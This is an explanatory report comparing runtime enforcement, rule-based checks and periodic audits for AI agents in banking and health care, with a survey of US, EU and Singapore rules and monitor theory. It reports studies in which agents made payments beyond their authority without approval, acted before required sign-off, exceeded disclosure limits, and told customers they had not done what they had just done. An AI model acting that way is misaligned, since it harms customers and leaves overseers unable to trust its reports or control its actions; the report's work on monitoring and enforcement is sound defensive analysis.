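# Keeping AI agents compliant in regulated industries: built-in enforcement and audit trails compared with periodic audits and rule-based checks

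## AI agents and three ways of keeping them within the rules

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides, step by step, which actions to take to finish a task. An agent at a bank can look up a customer's account, refund a late fee and email the customer about it, whereas a chatbot can only explain the fee. Firms in finance, health care and other regulated industries now use agents for such work. There are broadly three ways to keep these agents within the law: periodic audits by outsiders, rule-based checks that report breaches, and runtime enforcement, which decides on each action before it takes effect.

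In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on an in-house platform. Four UK regulators say that existing rules on data protection, consumer protection, finance and online safety already apply to agents, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

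### Tool calls and execution paths

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps. Unless the agent can run its own code, every action goes through the harness, so a control there can act on a request before it takes effect.

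Suppose a customer writes that she has lost her job and cannot pay a €35 late fee. The agent might look up her account, read the fee policy, refund the fee and email her. Or it might look up her account, search her old letters, open a hardship case and email her about that. Each of these is an execution path, the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task, including each step's input and output. A conventional workflow program follows a sequence that somebody wrote in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it works. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

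### Why the same agent complies once and not the next time

A language model normally chooses each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can produce a different tool call the second time. The difference can then grow, because the model reads each result before making its next decision. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which question-answering agents took 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs.

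In a bank, this variation can determine whether a payment is authorised. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models fifty simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that its approval request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, though it had authority for only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval and then sent the same sum. Rupawalla audited nine of the tasks for unauthorised payments. Of the 255 attempts at those tasks that made a payment, 41 paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Grok 4.7 was the only model with no such payments.

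Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, found the same pattern in general office work. They ran each of 100 tasks three times, and the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84.0% of them at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, the agent stood in for a television programming director and needed the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser new airtime. It followed that rule in one run but made the offer too early in the other two. The 50% figure probably understates how reliable the agent would be in an average office, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed. They also found that extra reasoning cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. This result bears more directly on compliance, because a prohibition requires an agent to hold back.

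Removing randomness from a model's output does not stop an agent from breaking rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated retail bank at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. Violation rates still varied with the information the models were given. In one set-up, the agent had to find the bank's policy by keyword search. It broke a rule in 17.1% of the 111 runs where the search found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the other 513. This comparison is rough because awkward requests may also be harder to search for. In a cleaner comparison, adding a long, harmless customer history to the same cases raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%.

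A deployment can also go outside its limits with no change to the firm's own code. Hsu and colleagues point out that this can happen without anyone deciding on it, when a supplier updates the model, a tool catalogue grows or a login gains new rights. The cause hardly matters to the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two, which exposes the airline to legal liability as well as complaints.

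### Audits, checks and enforcement

In a periodic audit, someone outside the firm examines its systems, records and controls at intervals. Once a year, for example, an auditor samples the agent's conversations and logs, inspects its settings and questions the staff who run it.

A rule-based check compares a document, message, transaction or log with fixed rules and reports any breach, but does not by itself stop the action. For example, a script might run each night and list every marketing email sent to customers who had not consented.

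Runtime enforcement places a control between the agent and its tools that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. When the agent tries to send that same marketing email, the control checks the customer's consent and blocks the call.

| | Periodic audit | Rule-based check | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | At intervals, often months after the action | Usually after the action, sometimes within minutes | Before each action |
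| What it covers | Samples of records, system settings, the firm's own controls | Whatever message, transaction or log the firm feeds into it | The proposed action, plus earlier steps if the control keeps track of them |
| Can it stop the action? | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Who runs it | An outsider | The firm or its supplier | The firm or its supplier |

The columns describe the usual combinations of features, but firms can combine the features differently. This is easiest to see with timing and the power to stop an action. Kaptein and colleagues describe an engine that can apply the same policies either before each call goes out, when it can prevent a breach, or afterwards from the logs, when it can only raise an alert. A firm that rents its agent from a supplier may have only the second option if the supplier provides logs but no way to intercept calls.

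Checking more often does not make up for gaps in what a control covers. In Huyut's simulated bank, the agents broke a rule in 287 runs. In 26.1% of those, two language models acting as judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal from a loan after the 14-day window had closed. When the customer then pressed for an exception, it replied that the window had closed and it could not process the withdrawal. Anyone reading only the conversation would see a correct refusal. Huyut treats the percentage as approximate because the customer's scripted follow-up may have invited the denial. Even so, a bank that reviews every transcript daily could miss breaches that a yearly audit of the action log would find.

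A control can also be able to refuse an action before it happens, yet lack the history it needs to judge that action. Ordinary access permissions stop an agent from using tools it has no right to use, but they do not take account of what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read a database and send email has everything it needs to leak the database.

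As for who runs the control, Hsu and colleagues propose a ladder of assurance on which independence is the only thing that changes between the top two rungs. If a bank runs a set of tests on its own agent, the result is a "validated" profile. If a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests, it is a "verified" one. (The bottom rung, "asserted", rests on the bank's own documents.)

The three approaches overlap, partly because their names describe different things. "Rule-based" describes how a control checks an action, "runtime" describes when it does so, and "periodic audit" mostly describes who is looking and how often. Runtime enforcement uses rules too. The nightly script and the control in front of the email tool may contain the same line about consent, but only the control can block the call. Auditors also work from rules, and much of what they examine is the output of the other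 two approaches: whether the firm wrote the right rules, whether the control was switched on, and what it let through. A firm choosing between the approaches is therefore choosing a position on each of the four axes.

### Compliance by design

Much of the writing on agents presents runtime enforcement as "compliance by design", a phrase older than agents. Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri (2007) used it in *Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance* for an alternative to the two approaches then on the market, which were manual audits by consultants and software that ran hard-coded checks over a firm's systems. Both worked after the fact, and the hard-coded checks soon became too numerous to maintain as laws changed. They proposed writing the legal requirements down formally and building them into the design of the business process. For instance, to prevent payments to suppliers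 that do not exist, the purchasing process would require one officer to create a purchase request and a different one to approve it.

This worked because a business process sets out in advance the orders in which its tasks can run. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) gives a small example in which task A is followed either by C alone or by B and then D and E in either order. That process can run in exactly three ways. Before the firm uses the process, a program can check all three and report whether any of them violates an obligation.

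The other root is privacy regulation. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, set out "privacy by design". She asks firms to prevent privacy breaches before they happen, make the protective setting the default and build protection into the system's core. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now imposes a duty of this kind. Later accounts often omit her sixth principle, that outsiders should be able to verify that the system works as promised. Privacy by design therefore included independent examination from the start.

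Governatori's checker needs a map of the possible paths, but nobody can list an agent's paths in advance. The check therefore has to happen when the agent acts, not at the planning stage, which is roughly what the phrase means now. *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, written by the law firm Foley & Lardner with the founders of XY.AI, which builds agents for health care, describes policies as executable logic. If a payer's contract requires prior authorisation for a procedure, the system starts the authorisation before anyone can schedule the procedure. An auditor then checks whether the system is configured correctly rather than whether staff followed the policy. The shift the piece describes is real enough, though it offers no measurements and XY.AI sells the product it favours.

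The term "built in" leaves unclear where the control sits. A rule in the agent's instructions makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one. A check inside the agent's own program is stronger, but an agent that can write code might get around it, and the firm cannot update or audit the check separately from the agent. Kaptein and colleagues therefore reserve the word "enforcement" for controls outside the agent, which no action can bypass.

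### A bank's agent and its six duties

A single example makes the comparison easier to follow. A bank runs a customer-service agent that can look up accounts, send email, refund fees and decide hardship requests, in which customers who cannot pay ask for relief. It also shares a document search with the rest of the bank. Real banks are close to this. Canada's BMO was promoting automated card servicing by agents in December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026), and Britain's NatWest has tested agents that investigate complaints, as The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports. The example agent has six duties:

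- It sends no marketing email to a customer who has not consented.
- Once the bank has erased a customer's data, the agent discloses none of it, including anything left over in its own memory or notes.
- Every customer who asks for erasure gets an answer within the legal deadline.
- After reading restricted deal data, such as papers on a merger that the bank has not announced, it sends no email outside the bank.
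- It treats customer groups equally, so that people in like circumstances have a like chance of hardship relief whatever their age, sex or ethnic origin.
- It treats each customer fairly, which for a hardship request includes weighing that person's own situation.

An unwanted marketing email is a single event, a missed deadline is a failure to act in time, and unequal treatment shows up only across many decisions. One kind of control is therefore unlikely to suit all six.

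### Who argues for what

Keivan Navaie, a Lancaster University professor and former adviser to the UK's data protection regulator, argues in a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that paper controls and periodic audits "cannot carry the load alone". Navaie gives the example of an agent asked to book a follow-up with a doctor. Along the way, it sends the doctor's message to an outside summarising service, notices a mention of diabetes in an attachment and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". A harmless task now involves processing health data through services that the firm's privacy assessment may never have covered, and the data is long gone by the next audit. Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, takes a similar view and has proposed checkpoints that test an agent's authority before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

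Others trust outside examiners more, because they worry that a firm that writes the rules, operates the control and keeps the log is checking its own work. Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and colleagues observe that customers, boards and supervisors all currently depend on the deploying firm's competence and its description of itself, and that even the teams running agents do not always know everything their agents can reach. Hsu and colleagues still count a firm's own tests as evidence of a lesser grade, though a stricter version of this view would accept nothing below the "verified" rung. They also concede that any examination, internal or external, describes one configuration at one time, and that a new model or tool can invalidate it.

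In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reject the choice between these approaches. They argue that before deployment, one can inspect an agent's code but not its behaviour. While it runs, one can watch and stop its actions, but only inside the system one controls. Afterwards, one can gather records from many systems, but nobody can recreate a record that no system made. Even if blocking comes first, they add, a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. Their tests all use tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a working agent. But their main argument does not depend on those tests. If the bank's agent emails a customer's data to the wrong person and no system logged what the agent had read beforehand, an examiner who arrives in the spring can establish that the email was sent, but very little about why.

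## What regulators require of firms that use agents

A bank that doesn't log what its agent reads breaks a rule only if a rule requires that log. Anyone setting up controls therefore starts by listing the firm's duties and the proof a regulator will want for each. The main forms of proof are controls that prevent breaches, records of what happened, ongoing monitoring, and independent review.

Most laws that bind firms do not mention AI agents, which are discussed mainly in documents without legal force. A US bank can ignore its regulator's advice on agents without breaking a rule, but fair lending laws still apply to it when software makes the decision. A list of requirements is therefore more useful if it gives the legal force of each text along with its contents.

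### US banks: guidance that leaves agents out

Until April 2026, the main US text on how banks should control the models behind their decisions was a 2011 letter on "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then replaced it. The new text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited as SR 26-2, and in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

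Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it as products and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. These experts can be the bank's own employees. If internal auditors take part, they judge whether this work is rigorous but don't repeat it.

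The guidance does not apply directly to agents. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Their definition of a model also leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. Suppose the example bank's agent receives a hardship request, gets a credit score from a conventional statistical model and grants relief, and a fixed-rule control then checks the amount. The guidance covers the statistical model, but not the agent that made the decision or the control meant to catch the agent's mistakes.

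The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is not binding. The agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Agents are also still subject to supervision. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out, and supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

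Other laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, apply whatever the bank calls its software. The Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds including sex, age and national origin, and requires them to give reasons when they turn down an application for credit. A lender that uses an agent to decide applications therefore needs a usable record of why the agent refused each one.

The agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request lets agencies gather views before they decide whether to write rules. In June, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

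### What bank examiners ask

Reuters, citing a few unnamed people, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to have banks identify where they use AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked how banks oversee suppliers and subcontractors, how they protect client data, who supervises the AI, what the bank would do if the AI failed, and whether there was a "kill switch". One person said that AI now comes up in every bank examination. The sources said the regulators were trying to understand the technology and were not yet prescribing anything.

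Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by the autumn examiners were asking US banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Such a question does not legally require a bank to have a particular control, but the bank has to answer it, and a good answer needs evidence. For example, a bank that says it can shut an agent down within a minute will want the record of a drill in which it did so.

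Many banks will get similar questions from state examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC went further in November and issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order, and does not refer to machines smarter than people. The framework partly fills the gap the agencies left in April, since the OCC says it applies more to generative and agentic systems than to older models.

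Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of the technology's complexity. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). On this view, the agent's power to refund fees at the example bank deserves more attention than the quality of its writing.

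The framework touches on all four kinds of proof. For prevention, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what the agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene in practice. Monitoring may include real-time observation, and should cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC groups testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls keep working.

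Nearly every recommendation in the framework uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets neither enforceable standards nor supervisory expectations. A bank can still use it as a fair guide to the questions an OCC examiner will ask. Some state officials want more than nonbinding guidance. In September, before the framework appeared, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general were asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal agencies that had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance.

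### US brokers: suggestions on top of binding rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It publishes a yearly report on what its staff have seen. The 2026 edition, released in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

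These reports are not rules. FINRA describes the 2026 edition as "an up-to-date, evolving resource or library of information for firms", and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says it creates no new legal obligations. The edition's advice on agents lists things that firms "may want to consider", according to DLA Piper (2025). The following month, FINRA was still asking firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

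The 2027 edition, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope, that one invented fact can lead to further errors, and that "limited auditability" can make these problems worse. It suggests that firms limit agents' access to systems, keep them out of systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, log their activity in detail, and establish clear authority to shut an agent down.

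Taken literally, the suggestion about payments would rule out much of what firms want agents to do. If the example bank were a broker, its agent could look up accounts and send email but could not refund a fee. A firm can decline the suggestion, but it would be wise to record its reasons and what it does instead.

FINRA Rule 3110, which is binding, requires each firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. It does not mention agents or define what is reasonable for them. DLA Piper interpreted FINRA's 2026 report to mean that a firm needs at least some human oversight or quality testing to show that its procedures for generative AI meet this standard. Nonbinding suggestions could likewise become evidence of what a reasonable firm does once much of the industry has adopted them.

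Other binding rules cover records and review. Under existing duties, an agent's message to a customer can count as correspondence or as a retail communication, depending on who receives it and how widely it is sent. The firm must review and keep the message under the rules for that category (Plyler, 2025, *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*). FINRA Rule 3120 requires firms to test their supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year, though firms can do the testing themselves. Fewer rules require firms to block violations before they happen. The main example is the SEC's market access rule, which requires automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange.

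### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer than the US texts to requiring all four kinds of proof. But its heavier duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use. In finance, these include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

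An agent that refunds late fees is probably not high-risk. The same agent may become high-risk if it also decides hardship requests and has to judge whether the customer can repay. The Act has no category for agents, so a bank has to repeat this analysis whenever it gives the agent a new task. This is harder with an agent than with a fixed workflow, because adding a task may take only a new sentence in the agent's instructions.

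Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it operates. The provider (usually the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks must keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

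Article 14 is preventive. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act does not require a person to approve each credit decision, so a human "on the loop" can satisfy it. This oversight may be of little use with a fast agent, because halting the agent does not recall emails it has already sent.

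Article 43 requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market or into use. This "conformity assessment" need not be independent. Providers of credit-assessment systems do it themselves, though certain biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that it did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Hsu and colleagues' warning about supplier updates applies here, because a new version of the underlying model could be such a change even if no one at the bank has changed the agent.

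Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the provision is probably the one that best fits agents that call on one another. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

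These high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Many guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026, from before the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties. The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

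A bank with EU customers has duties even before December 2027, because the GDPR already applies to its agent. The bank must answer an erasure request within one month, or up to three in complicated cases. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and refusing hardship relief could well be one. When the law allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the customer has consented, the customer can still ask for a person to review it. The bank must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, which in practice means keeping records even where no article requires a log.

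### Health records and drug records

In US health care, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic patient data. It covers hospitals, insurers and other health organisations, along with suppliers that handle the data for them. The rule long predates AI agents, but some of its wording fits them well. Its access standard allows access only to "those persons or software programs" that have been given access rights.

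The standard on audit controls requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data. Because activity must be examined as well as recorded, collecting logs that nobody reads is not enough. A separate provision requires regular review of audit logs and access reports. The rule does not list which events to log, so a hospital could record that its agent opened a patient's file without recording what the agent then passed to another tool.

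HIPAA also requires a periodic evaluation of security, including when the organisation's operations change. Introducing an agent is plausibly such a change. The organisation's own staff may do the evaluation, so HIPAA does not guarantee an outside review. Good logs also do not make a disclosure lawful. In Navaie's example, an agent sends a doctor's message to an outside summarising service. A US hospital would normally need a contract with that service on protecting the data before the agent sent anything.

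The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules in 21 CFR Part 11 apply to electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug maker's production records or data from a clinical trial. The rules require secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the trail must be available for the FDA to review and copy.

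Two other provisions of Part 11 get less attention but come close to runtime enforcement. Authority checks must ensure that only authorised people can use the system, sign a record or alter it. "Operational system checks" must, where appropriate, enforce the permitted order of steps. If a drug maker's procedure requires a test result before a batch is released, the system should block the release until it has the result. An agent would need a control that takes account of its earlier steps.

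In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's specific requirements on validation and audit trails, but would continue to enforce those on access, authority checks and the order of steps. Firms must still meet any record-keeping duties in the underlying drug and device rules. Part 11 also ties each electronic signature to one individual, so an agent cannot sign a record in its own name. A person has to sign it and is accountable for what the agent prepared.

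### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore instead wrote a framework specifically for agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary and applies across industries. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly.

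The advice on prevention is the most concrete. A firm should choose suitable tasks for agents, restrict the tools and data each agent can access, and give agents identities so that it can trace their actions. It should also set checkpoints that require a person's approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. The example bank could let its agent refund a €35 fee alone but require a person's approval before the agent refuses hardship relief.

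People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem the framework also addresses and the AI Act mentions more briefly. The framework recommends training approvers and regularly checking whether their oversight still works. Before deployment, firms should test whether the agent follows policy and uses its tools correctly, as well as whether it completes the task. Afterwards, they should monitor the agent and log what it does.

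This framework is voluntary, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to whatever the agent does. Banks there may soon face firmer requirements if the financial regulator, MAS, adopts the checkpoints it has proposed.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Legal force | Prevention | Records | Ongoing monitoring | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance on models (SR 26-2) | Not binding; excludes agents | Limits on a model's use where needed | Inventory and documentation | Yes | Expert challenge and internal audit |
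| US framework for national bank examiners | Not binding; covers agents | Defined permissions, human approval | Documentation and auditability | Yes, including in real time | Internal audit and independent challenge |
| US brokerage rules | Binding; silent on agents | Reasonable supervision; checks on orders before trading | Communications and business records | Supervisory review | Yearly testing, which the firm can do itself |
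| FINRA's reports | Suggestions; cover agents | Narrow access, shutdown authority | Detailed activity logs | Human oversight or quality testing | Left to the rules above |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; no category for agents | Human oversight, ability to stop the system | Automatic logs | By provider and deployer | Self-assessment for credit; outside assessor for some other uses |
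| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding; silent on agents | Access rights for people and software | Activity in systems with patient data | Regular review of logs | Periodic evaluation, which can be internal |
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 11 | Binding, with some discretion in enforcement; silent on agents | Authority checks, enforced order of steps | Time-stamped audit trail | Little beyond validation | FDA inspection |
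| Singapore's framework | Voluntary; written for agents | Limited tools, approval at checkpoints | Logs and traceable identities | Yes | Testing, with no duty to use an outsider |

Record-keeping is the most common requirement among the binding regimes, but none of them specifies what a complete record of an agent's work would contain. Part 11 covers creating, changing and deleting records, but not reading them. HIPAA covers reading, but only in systems with patient data. The AI Act leaves the list of events largely to the provider. This gap matters for the example bank because its duty on restricted deal data depends on what the agent has read.

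The law is also vague about how records must identify who acted. If an agent works under an employee's login, a log can meet a requirement to record the user's name and still attribute the agent's actions to the employee. The Singapore framework addresses this directly, but it is not binding.

A harder gap in the rules concerns agents that comply on one run but not the next. Fair-lending and privacy laws make no allowance for a set number of breaches, while supervision rules require only a reasonable system. No regulator has said how often an agent may fail before its controls stop being reasonable, or how many times a firm should repeat a test to measure its failure rate. The firm has to choose both numbers itself and be ready to defend them to an examiner.

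## Which kind of control can catch which kind of breach

A firm can sort its duties by the form a breach would take before it buys any control, because that form limits which controls can catch the breach. Much of this sorting comes from computer science, where researchers have studied since 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce.

Which control can catch a breach depends on whether somebody can point to the step at which it happens, whether it is a failure to act, and whether it shows only across many cases. It also depends on whether competent people would disagree that it is a breach, and whether the control can observe the events it needs. If a duty raises several of these problems, it helps to split it into parts.

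### Breaches at a definite step

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Schneider found that any such policy meets three conditions:

- One can judge each run of the program by itself, without looking at other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a breach pass in the hope of a remedy.
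- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a "safety property". Informally, it says that some specified bad thing never happens. (The term is much older than the field of AI safety.)

In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. It starts in a state where it allows everything, and the first file read moves it to a state where it refuses every message. Similarly, under the example bank's duty on restricted deal data, an agent may not send outside email after it has read merger papers.

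That duty needs a stateful check, whose result depends on what happened earlier. A stateless check is enough for the duty on marketing email, because it can assess each email on its own by looking up the customer's consent. Ordinary access permissions are even simpler than stateless checks.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's earlier actions can matter. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B was given a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. With no control, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With a control that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A control that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every breach and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. The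 need for a control also depended on the model, since an agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without one.

Newer monitors for agents work this way. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, builds on Schneider's result and checks rules about the whole sequence of tool calls.

A firm can replace a duty that no monitor can enforce exactly with a stricter rule that one can, because blocking more than necessary never breaks a safety property. The example bank has done this with its deal data. It wants no outsider to learn of the merger. Schneider shows that limits on the flow of information are not safety properties, because whether an email gives something away depends partly on what the agent would have written if the papers had said something else. The bank's rule, "No outside email after reading the papers", is cruder, but a monitor can enforce it.

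The drawback is false positives, which are permitted actions that a control flags or stops. If a search happens to return a merger paper, for example, the agent can't email a customer about a €35 fee until that task ends. A control that blocks every action ensures full compliance but makes the agent useless.

### Duties to act by a deadline

A monitor that works by blocking actions cannot make a required action happen. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing. The breach also never becomes final at any particular step, because the seller could still deliver later.

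A deadline solves only the second of these problems. A month after a customer asks for erasure, anyone can see that the bank is late. But it is the passing of time that puts the bank in breach, and no control can block that. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made the point precise by separating controllable events, which a control can prevent, from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

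- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time. The breach would be a login, which the control can refuse, so it can enforce the rule.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three units of time. The breach would be a clock tick, so the control can detect it but not prevent it.

Schneider noted that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it can halt the program, but it can't enforce a limit in clock time, because it can't stop the clock. This suggests a partial remedy for the bank. A block can't ensure that the customer gets an answer within a month, but it can prevent the case from being closed before the customer has one.

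Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor able to insert or hold back actions, as well as block them, can enforce more than safety properties. For instance, it could enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this fails for a control that must decide on each action as it happens. If it lets the payment through, it cannot take the money back if no confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. Holding the payment is also awkward, because an agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next.

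A more promising approach is for the control to cause the missing action itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) labels each event by whether a control can observe, suppress or cause it. A control can suppress the use of a customer's data if software needs its permission first, and it can cause an erasure if it can call the database's delete function. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) likewise describe controls that use a system's existing functions to prevent a breach rather than compensate for it later.

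EnfGuard, a tool presented in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025), can enforce deadlines. Its algorithm keeps a queue of outstanding duties, removes each one when an event fulfils it, and triggers the required action if a deadline is about to pass. The maximum rate it could handle ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 events a second, depending on the benchmark, which is far more than a bank's erasure requests would need.

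The GDPR requires the bank to tell customers what it has done about their requests, so someone has to find the data and decide which of it other laws oblige the bank to keep. A control that sent every waiting customer a form letter on day 29 would not meet this requirement, even though the log would show no missed deadlines. It is more useful for the control to escalate unanswered requests, for instance to a member of staff on day 15 and a manager on day 25. The timer should also cover extensions, because a bank that needs up to three months must tell the customer so within the first month.

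Runtime enforcement has little advantage for requests with a one-month deadline. A nightly rule-based check that lists open requests by age does nearly as well, since a delay of a few hours makes no difference over a month.

### Patterns across many cases

Some policies apply to a whole set of runs, so no single run can satisfy or break them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these policies hyperproperties. One example is a requirement that the average response time across all runs stay below one second. A slow run may be harmless under this policy, and you can only tell by looking at the other runs. If the average had to stay below one second within every run, a single slow run would be a breach.

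Equal treatment is a policy of this kind. Suppose the agent refuses hardship relief to a 70-year-old, and the file contains plausible reasons. Whether this is unequal treatment depends on how the agent treats 40-year-olds with similar files.

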